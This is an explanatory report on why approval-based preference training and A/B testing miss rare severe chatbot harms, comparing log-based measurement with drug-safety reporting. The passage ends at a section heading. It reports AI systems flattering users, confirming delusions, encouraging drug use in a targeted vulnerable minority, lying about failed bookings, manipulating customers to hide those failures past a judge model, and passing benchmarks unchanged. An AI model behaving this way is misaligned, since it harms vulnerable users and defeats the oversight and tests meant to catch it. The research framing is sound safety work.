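# Detecting rare severe harms that preference training on average approval conceals

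## Approval ratings, rare harms and how drug safety looks for them

In preference training, developers use people's judgements of a chatbot's answers to adjust the model so that it produces more of the answers people rate higher. Chatbots learn part of their behaviour this way, and the method works on averages. A severe harm that falls on a few users hardly moves an average, so a developer that judges a new version by its approval rate, the share of ratings that are positive, can release a more harmful chatbot without noticing. Even a small share of users can be many people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT has over 800 million weekly users. If each of them had one conversation a week, and one more conversation in 10,000 went badly wrong, the change would harm 80,000 people every week.

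Drug regulators have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. A medicine can pass its trials and still injure one patient in several thousand, and regulators look for such injuries by collecting reports after the medicine goes on sale. It is an open question whether that approach suits chatbots or whether developers have better methods available.

### How preference training works

A developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text from a large body of writing, trains it on examples of good answers, and then begins preference training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard two-step form of preference training.

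In the first step, human annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then fits a preference model (the technical literature says "reward model") to their choices. This is a second model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

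If two responses have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 4.6 gives it a 99% chance. Fitting the preference model means finding the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable.

In the second step, the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score over all prompts, minus a penalty if the chatbot drifts too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the chatbot may learn to exploit the preference model's errors. Each kind of conversation counts in the average according to how often it occurs, regardless of the stakes.

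The annotators who make these comparisons are usually paid workers following written instructions. Ordinary users give a different kind of feedback by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added those thumbs to the signals that scored answers during training. OpenAI also considered users' ratings when deciding whether to release the update. It gave a candidate version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares one group on the new version with another on the old, and looked at aggregate measures such as thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

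Developers now often supplement human choices with synthetic data, which a model generates from a written specification or "constitution" of principles, although Sharma and colleagues judge that human feedback still plays a central role. Some developers also let a language model compare responses. This scales well, but the chatbot may inherit that model's biases, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists both synthetic text and preference data. Written principles change the problem somewhat, because a principle can cover a case that no rater has met, provided its writer thought of it.

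### Why an average hides a rare harm

If a new version harms users in one more conversation per 10,000 than the old one did, the harm is easiest to detect when every harmed user notices and changes a thumbs up to a thumbs down. Even then, the approval rate falls by 0.01 of a percentage point, for example from 50% to 49.99%.

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of ratings n that an A/B test needs in each group, or arm, to see that fall:

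n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the old and new versions. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at 5%, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.8416 gives 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting a real change. The square of their sum is 7.849. The same formula applies to a test that ignores ratings and counts harmed conversations directly, with the rate rising from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

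| | Approval rate | Direct count of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Old version (p₁) | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| New version (p₂) | 49.99% | 2 in 10,000 |
| Term in square brackets | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Difference, squared | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |
| Needed in each arm | about 392 million ratings | about 235,000 conversations |

The difference to detect is the same in both columns, but the figures differ by a factor of nearly 1,700 because approval ratings are much noisier. Users constantly disagree about length, tone and correctness, and at 50% approval that disagreement is as large as it can be. With a million ratings in each arm, chance alone typically moves the gap in approval by about 0.07 percentage points, seven times the effect of the harm.

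Even for a chatbot with 90% approval, the test needs about 141 million ratings per arm. Not every conversation yields a rating, either. If one in a hundred did, collecting 392 million ratings would take 39 billion conversations. The favourable assumption may also be false. Sharma and colleagues found higher approval for conversations of this kind, which suggests that a user whom the chatbot has flattered into a false belief may well press thumbs up. If so, no number of ratings will reveal the harm. The direct count also has a requirement that is easy to miss, which is someone who can recognise harmed conversations with few mistakes.

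Dilution also occurs during training, before any A/B test. Suppose a change of manner makes answers very slightly more pleasing to raters but does serious damage in one conversation in 10,000. Even if 999 raters in 1,000 would reject the damaging answer, the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula puts its score only 6.9 below the alternative. Spread over 10,000 conversations, that gap lowers the average score by 0.0007. If raters prefer the new manner in all the other conversations by 50.02% to 49.98%, the average rises by 0.0008, so the algorithm scores higher by adopting the change. This is partly because raters only compare answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that comparisons may hide the intensity of a preference. A rater who finds an answer a little dull and a rater who finds it dangerous record the same preference. The score gap grows with the agreement among raters, regardless of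 how severe the harm is.

Training can raise average approval without causing rare severe harms. The preference model scores each answer in the context of its prompt, so a chatbot that can distinguish dangerous conversations from others can learn to answer differently in them. Training on average approval causes harm when one trait, such as agreeableness, affects every conversation, or when the raters never saw dangerous conversations or failed to recognise them.

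### The rule of three

If nobody has seen a harm in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. A harm with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of never occurring, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain this "rule of 3" to drug-safety staff, who use it when a feared reaction has not appeared in a drug's trials. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, the approximation is good for samples above 30, but a zero also depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked.

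Trials of new medicines are small by this measure. The Stationery Office's *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (2004) mentions as few as 1,500 patients for a new chemical, and *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) says that studies generally include no more than 3,000. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, the upper bound on that reaction's rate is 1 in 1,000. Product information for doctors calls a reaction "rare" when it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, so a trial of this size with no cases cannot rule out a rare reaction. A reaction that affects 1 in 10,000 patients has a 74% chance of never appearing in such a trial, yet it will injure about a hundred people once a million have taken the drug.

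Hammad and colleagues give the example of a company that follows 6,000 patients for six months each, 3,000 patient-years in all, and sees no liver failure. The upper bound on its rate is then one case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure ordinarily occurs once in 100,000 patient-years, the trial can rule out only increases greater than a hundredfold.

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. Testers who find no harm in 10,000 conversations have ruled out rates above 3 in 10,000. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 conversations without harm. Even then, the bound holds only for conversations like the ones they tested.

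The bound also applies only to an average over users. A subgroup is a set of users who share a feature, such as age, or a state, such as acute distress. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users overall may affect 1 in 100 among the one per cent who are in crisis, and no one else. Hammad and colleagues warn that an average effect can mask such variation, and apply the rule of three within each subgroup, where the sample is smaller. If 300 of 3,000 trial patients are elderly and none of them suffers the reaction, the bound for the elderly is 1 in 100.

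### From thalidomide to the Yellow Card

Thalidomide went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1956 and in Britain in April 1958. Its manufacturer promoted it strongly for morning sickness. In 1959 German doctors reported the first babies with severely malformed limbs, but the manufacturer rejected suggestions of a link to the drug. Thalidomide came off the market in Germany and Britain in late 1961. It eventually caused an estimated 10,000 cases worldwide, more than 500 of them in Britain.

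The rule of three explains only part of this disaster. The harm also fell on a subgroup who had not taken the drug themselves. The Stationery Office's review recounts that manufacturers in Britain did not then have to satisfy any independent body that a drug was safe, and that there was no formal system for monitoring injuries after sale. To address both gaps, the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, which began work in 1963. On 4 May 1964 its chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, wrote to every doctor in the country asking for prompt reports of "any untoward condition in a patient" that a drug might have caused. Doctors did not have to prove the cause, and health ministers promised never to use the reports for discipline. The system was named the Yellow Card Scheme after its yellow reply cards.

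Within its first year the scheme was receiving up to 100 cards a week. The problems it later uncovered included psychiatric reactions to the acne drug isotretinoin, in 1998, and serious cardiovascular reactions to the stomach drug cisapride, which Britain suspended in 2000. For decades the committee and its successor refused reports from patients. The 2004 review recommended accepting them. By November 2025 the scheme had gathered more than 1.3 million reports, and members of the public were its largest contributors, according to the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator.

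The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. By analogy, a psychotic episode after weeks of long conversations with a chatbot is an adverse event even if the person would have become ill anyway. A spontaneous report is an unprompted account of a suspected harm from a user, relative or professional. A case that a developer finds by searching its own logs is not a spontaneous report, because the search is organised data collection. A report that someone sends after reading a newspaper story still counts as spontaneous, so the number of reports can jump even if the harm has not become more common.

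Enough reports, or a few striking ones, may amount to a signal. The European Medicines Agency defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a product and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, such as a change in how often a harm occurs or in whom. Either must be likely enough to justify investigation, but a signal does not prove it.

Reports alone are not enough to calculate a rate, which also requires a denominator: the number of people exposed or, for a chatbot, the number of users, conversations or messages. Forty reports might represent forty injuries or four thousand, among a hundred thousand users or a hundred million. The MHRA (2024) cautions against calculating the incidence of a reaction from Yellow Cards, because reporting varies with the seriousness of the reaction, publicity and how new the drug is. Chatbot developers can determine the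 denominator more easily, because their servers handle every conversation and can count them.

There are three main views of what to do about rare harms from chatbots. One is that developers should measure the harm directly in their own logs, which contain the conversations and the total count needed to calculate a rate. Another is that chatbots need a system for collecting and analysing adverse-event reports, like the one for drugs, because much of the harm happens after the user has closed the chat. A third is that developers should first change what training rewards and which tests a model must pass before release, so that fewer harms reach users.

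## Evidence that approval ratings miss harm to a few users

All three views assume that approval ratings miss rare severe harms. People who argue this often fail to distinguish three claims. The weakest is that average ratings don't show the harm. A stronger claim is that training doesn't remove the harm, because the preference model scores harmful and harmless answers about equally. The strongest is that training produces the harm, because rewarding a chatbot for approval teaches it to do damage it would not otherwise have done.

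If average ratings merely fail to show the harm, the developer needs a better measurement but doesn't need to change training. Better measurement won't be enough if training produces the harm, because the next round of training will produce it again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model was behaving badly. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

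Almost every check before the release had good results. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts, including most of those that tested behaviour. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users and answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

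The dissent came from expert testers, who chatted with each new model to judge its behavior. Some said the update "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, gives a slightly different account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. Four employees told them that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

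The ChatGPT flattery case is good evidence that averages can fail to show a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because the A/B test missed flattery that was common enough to cause a public backlash within days, although people liked it at first. Some of the people ChatGPT flattered may have been seriously harmed, but OpenAI's post-mortem gives no count of them.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is relevant to the claim that training produces harm. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and the new thumbs reward. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Nobody outside the company is better placed to judge, but OpenAI hedges the explanation,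 and the post-mortem describes no comparison with a model that had the other changes but not the thumbs reward.

The timing also suggests that the new reward was only part of the cause. In March, weeks before the update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the writers said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from March and had sycophancy problems of its own, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Although the emails reached the company early, they also give reason to doubt that users will report such harms, because the writers thought their conversations were incredible and were not complaining.

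OpenAI changed its release process more than its measurements of users. It committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to refine its core training techniques.

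### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, searched ordinary use of the company's chatbot, Claude, for conversations with "disempowerment potential". These conversations could lead users to hold false beliefs (reality distortion), make moral judgements that were not really their own (value judgment distortion) or act against their values (action distortion).

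Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 and classified them with language models:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. This left 110,233, about 7% of the sample.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. It also rated four "amplifying factors": the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot, dependence on it, and deference to it as an authority.
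3. If the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as an action based on a false belief or an expression of regret.
4. Opus summarised what it had seen, and software grouped similar summaries so that the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

A conversation counted as severe reality distortion if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) met this standard. In one typical group of these conversations, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that coincidences and technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them. In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or divine beings. Claude seldom invented the falsehood. More often, users brought a belief, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on it after Claude did.

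Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 conversation in 300. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think the last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

The rate of moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion combined, varied greatly by subject. It was about 8% in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each in those on healthcare and wellness and on society and culture, and below 1% in those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An overall average therefore gives the most weight to conversations in which this harm is least likely.

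### How users rated the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of them. Approval was higher than this for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whichever of the three kinds it was. It was also higher when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was much lower when users had apparently acted against their values or taken on moral judgements that were not their own.

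This is the most direct evidence that average ratings fail to show the harm, because the users and ratings were real. The pattern held in every subject area, so it is not only a result of users rating personal conversations more kindly than coding help.

The low ratings for harmful actions are partly a result of the method. The classifier used expressed regret as one of the signs of these cases, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs up. The low ratings do suggest that ratings can reflect harm once the user has recognised it.

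The monthly approval rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Over roughly the same period, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A developer that tracked only approval would have missed this and seen a steadily improving product.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim that Claude became more harmful. The increase in flagged conversations roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. Better models may also have given people fewer coding failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Fewer complaints would also have raised the approval rate. But this shift cannot fully explain the increase in flagged conversations, because their share also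 rose within the high-risk subjects.

The ratings have other weaknesses as evidence:

- Users choose whether to rate, and those who do may be unusual.
- Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sober reply.
- The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow what happened to anyone afterwards.
- They checked the classifier for adopted false beliefs against only a handful of examples, which makes the high approval in that group suggestive at best.
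- All the data came from one company's chatbot, whose manner and users differ from those of its competitors.

### Whether a preference model would remove the behaviour

High user ratings do not show whether training will encourage the behaviour, since developers combine several sources of reward. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model directly, using best-of-N sampling. A chatbot writes N answers to the same prompt, the preference model scores them, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards, so the method gives an idea of how training would change the chatbot, without the expense of training it.

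The test used 360 conversations selected from 3,600 generated ones. Each ended with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a claim to validate or a plea to be told what to do, and the 360 were those that most readily drew such replies from a model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each conversation without those instructions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers were disempowering. The preference model was a standard one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

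The share of disempowering answers did not change substantially as N increased. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the chatbot's answers to some prompt are disempowering. A perfect preference model would choose one only if all N answers were disempowering, which has a probability of 0.5ᴺ. That is 6% when N is 4, and about one in four billion when N is 32. A preference model whose choices were unrelated to disempowerment would choose a disempowering answer half the time, whatever the value of N. The standard model behaved much more like this second model, even though better answers were often available.

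The result supports the claim that training fails to remove the behaviour, but it is also some evidence against the claim that training produces it. If the preference model had learned only the preferences in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the share should have risen with N. Its training for honesty and harmlessness may have offset those preferences.

It is unclear how far this finding applies to severe harm, because many of the disempowering answers were mild. In one published example, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten lunch asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to eat now, take a short break, then work for 45 minutes. The other offers nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the first under the Bradley-Terry-Luce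 formula. Many people would share that preference. A preference model may well favour an answer that gives orders about lunch and still penalise one that confirms a delusion.

The grader also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. Such random errors make a preference model's preferences look weaker than they are.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Neither the ratings nor the best-of-N test involved training a chatbot. The best-known experiment that did is older and appears in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). It started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played users who talked about their problems as if to a therapist, tried to book travel with a tool that failed, asked whether to do something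 risky, or raised political questions.

After each round of conversations, the simulated users gave positive or negative feedback. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and used the new version in the next round. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers marked good or bad. It therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which aren't paired like annotators' comparisons.

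At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers in the situations under study. For instance, someone tempted by drugs approved of encouragement to take them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence and telling customers that failed bookings had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to use background details in the prompt to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and treated everyone else properly.

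Training finds this solution because it earns the most approval. Suppose each user always approves of the kind of answer they favour and never of the other kind. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice has an approval rate of 98%, and one that encourages everyone has 2%. A chatbot that distinguishes between the groups reaches 100%. It can gain the last two percentage points only by harming the minority, and the reward does not penalise that harm. In the main experiment, the background of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or overdependent. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed that hint and left some other difference between the groups.

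The experiments by Williams and colleagues support the claim that training produces harm, at least in simulation. They also support the claim that averages fail to show this harm, and extend that claim from ratings to standard tests. The trained chatbots were run through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even chatbots trained only on exploitable users often scored no worse than before. When 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbots' scores did not differ from the original model's. The benchmarks use fixed prompts that lack the details that set off the harmful replies.

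### Why safety data and filtering helped only partly

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely declined. The chatbot's benchmark scores improved, however, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the remedy was working. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the chatbot could learn good behaviour on the prompts in the safety data while also learning harmful behaviour with exploitable users, which users' thumbs ratings still rewarded.

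The other remedy was to filter the training data. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, regardless of what the user thought of them. The researchers tried several versions, including one that judged conversations against written principles and one that used vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting.

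Filtering answers with a judge failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the openly harmful answers, but the borderline ones that remained were enough to teach the chatbot to behave harmfully. In the booking setting, the judge caught false claims that a booking had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to hide failed bookings by talking customers out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this subtler manipulation, and a customer would probably miss it too.

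The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All these models are small and old by current standards.

The larger limitation is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The experiment shows what can happen if a minority rewards harm and approval drives training, but not how large that minority is in reality or whether it exists for a given kind of harm. Williams and colleagues reply that it is enough to find it plausible that a few real users behave this way. The later Claude ratings make this more plausible, since users who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave above-average approval. Williams and colleagues themselves describe their simulation of risky decisions as unrealistic.

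The danger also depends on who gives the feedback. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. When users give the feedback, it can also exploit individual weaknesses that they reveal in the conversation.

### Later tests of training on user feedback

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2% experiment on newer models. The closest later work with real users is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, but only about 0.1% of replies receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

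They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in how much the hearts counted, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which makes goodbyes a predictor of hearts. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

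Safety scores also fell in both versions. Users seldom give hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the model that predicted hearts tended to give refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering unsafe examples out of that model's training data, as Williams and colleagues had done with theirs, but this helped only marginally. They relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

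Because only the weight on hearts differed, this is stronger evidence about cause than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. Rewarding real users' approval produced behaviour the developer did not want, and a higher weight produced more of it. But the harm Han and colleagues recorded was modest, and some changes may have been improvements. In one of their examples, the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart offered an unhappy user a list of support resources. They also judged the version with a weight of 0.1 to be a healthy balance, which fits OpenAI's view that a strong primary reward can limit the effects of user feedback.

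The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rate of disempowerment potential when the topic was relationships. Han and colleagues did not measure what happened to vulnerable users in those conversations, and they could not have learned it from the number of hearts.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a little malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to make a model spread false information to others. Users too few to noticeably change an approval rate can therefore still change what a chatbot learns from its ratings.

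None of these experiments shows that training on real users' approval produces a severe harm in a small subgroup. A direct test would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might be learning to exploit vulnerable people, and collecting their ratings. Williams and colleagues said they used simulated users because of the cost and ethics of such an experiment.

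## The view that developers should measure harm in their own logs

A chatbot's developer can record nearly every conversation the chatbot has. Unlike a drug regulator, it therefore has both the cases of harm and the total number of conversations, which it needs to calculate how often harm occurs. Companies already track total usage closely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for example, uses aggregated data to follow how people on consumer plans use ChatGPT over time.

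Searching the logs also doesn't depend on users complaining. A search could have found the delighted users who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025, even if they had never written to him.

Measuring harm in logs is also fast. Detecting a rise in a harm from 1 to 2 in 10,000 conversations takes about 235,000 conversations in each arm of a test. If 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users tried a new version and each had one conversation a week, OpenAI would collect that many in about five hours. Sorting them would take longer, but the whole comparison would still take only days.

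A developer can also pool failures that are too rare to show a pattern separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a language model for three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally omits information, with no clear trend. When the hospital pools the three, it finds that the omissions occur when the input is too long. Rare cases of flattery about a user's health, marriage and religious visions could likewise share one cause.

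The logs do have gaps. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no conversations, and a developer that releases a model for people to run on their own computers sees none of that use.

### How Clio works

Millions of conversations are too many for people to read, and most users would not want them to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's solution, in which language models do the reading and analysts see only summaries of groups. An analysis of a sensitive subject has six steps:

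1. **Screening.** A language model selects the relevant conversations. For Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), the company started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed those that produced content such as stories and blog posts, and kept those in which people had emotional or personal needs. This left 131,484, or 2.9%.
2. **Classification and summary.** For each conversation, Clio records attributes such as its language, its length and whether Claude resisted a request. A model also summarises the topic, under instructions to leave out anything private.
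3. **Clustering.** Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the nearest ones.
4. **Minimum sizes.** Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. **Description and audit.** A model gives each remaining cluster a title and summary, again without private details. Another check removes clusters whose summaries still contain some.
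6. **Browsing.** Clio arranges the clusters from broad to narrow, and analysts explore them on a map.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. It also sorts common topics well. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Clio has more difficulty detecting rare harms. Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations and a harm occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000. A sample of 100,000 contains about ten cases, so Clio either discards them or absorbs them into a larger cluster about something else. A sample of a million contains about a hundred, which Clio can show as a separate cluster only if it groups at least half of them together. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns and cannot prove that a behaviour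 is absent.

Screening and classification avoid this problem because the developer counts individual conversations before any clustering. Sharma and colleagues counted severe reality distortion this way. But a classifier needs a definition of the harm, so someone must have already thought of it. Clustering can find a harm that nobody expected, as long as it is common.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum sizes and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. One such search found a network of accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic also used Clio to check its other safety classifiers, and found that they had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a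 translation. These successes mostly concern people misusing Claude, and spammers leave many near-identical conversations, whereas people in a crisis may have little in common.

### OpenAI's figures on distressed users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports the best-known example of a developer counting rare events in its logs. The table gives OpenAI's estimates and the corresponding numbers of people, which the technology newsletter Platformer calculated from 800 million weekly users. The last column gives the estimated fall, after an update to GPT-5, in responses that did not fully meet OpenAI's guidelines.

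| Possible signs of | Weekly users | People | Messages | Fall in substandard responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% |

The figure for suicidal messages has a broader definition than the one for users. It includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

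OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition and to good and bad responses, and asked outside clinicians to review them. It then used the guides to estimate how often conversations with those signs occur. OpenAI calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and warns that later figures may not be comparable. The events are so rare that small changes in method can alter the figures a great deal, and catching a useful share of them means accepting false alarms. Some users appear in more than one row.

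These percentages measure distress among users, not harm done by ChatGPT. The 0.15% includes people who mention a suicidal plan and receive excellent help, while OpenAI's system may never detect a person whom ChatGPT slowly talks into a false belief. Many users would be in distress whatever the chatbot did. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

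The last column is closer to a measure of harm because it concerns what ChatGPT wrote. It also shows how a developer can use logs to compare versions, in this case the updated GPT-5 and the 15 August version. But OpenAI published only the relative reductions. A drop from 10% of responses to 3.5% and a drop from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, but the first leaves ten times as many bad responses.

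The size of the improvement also depends on who measures it. On an automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of substandard responses fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired responses, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

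Bad responses may also be harder to detect than users' distress. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested an automated monitor on 100 clinician-written conversations between users and an AI therapist. The monitor found every conversation in which the user showed thoughts of self-harm, but only 74% of those in which the therapist handled such thoughts badly.

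OpenAI does not appear to have updated its three percentages since. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) covers the company's first report on teenagers, published in October 2026, and gives that figure as a daily average. Fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. Neither figure measures harm, and the average is a poor guide to the few teenagers who might be in trouble. The nearest figure from another company is Sharma and colleagues' estimate that 1 in 300 Claude conversations involves a severely vulnerable user. It is a share of conversations, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's shares of users.

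### Counting risky behaviour reply by reply

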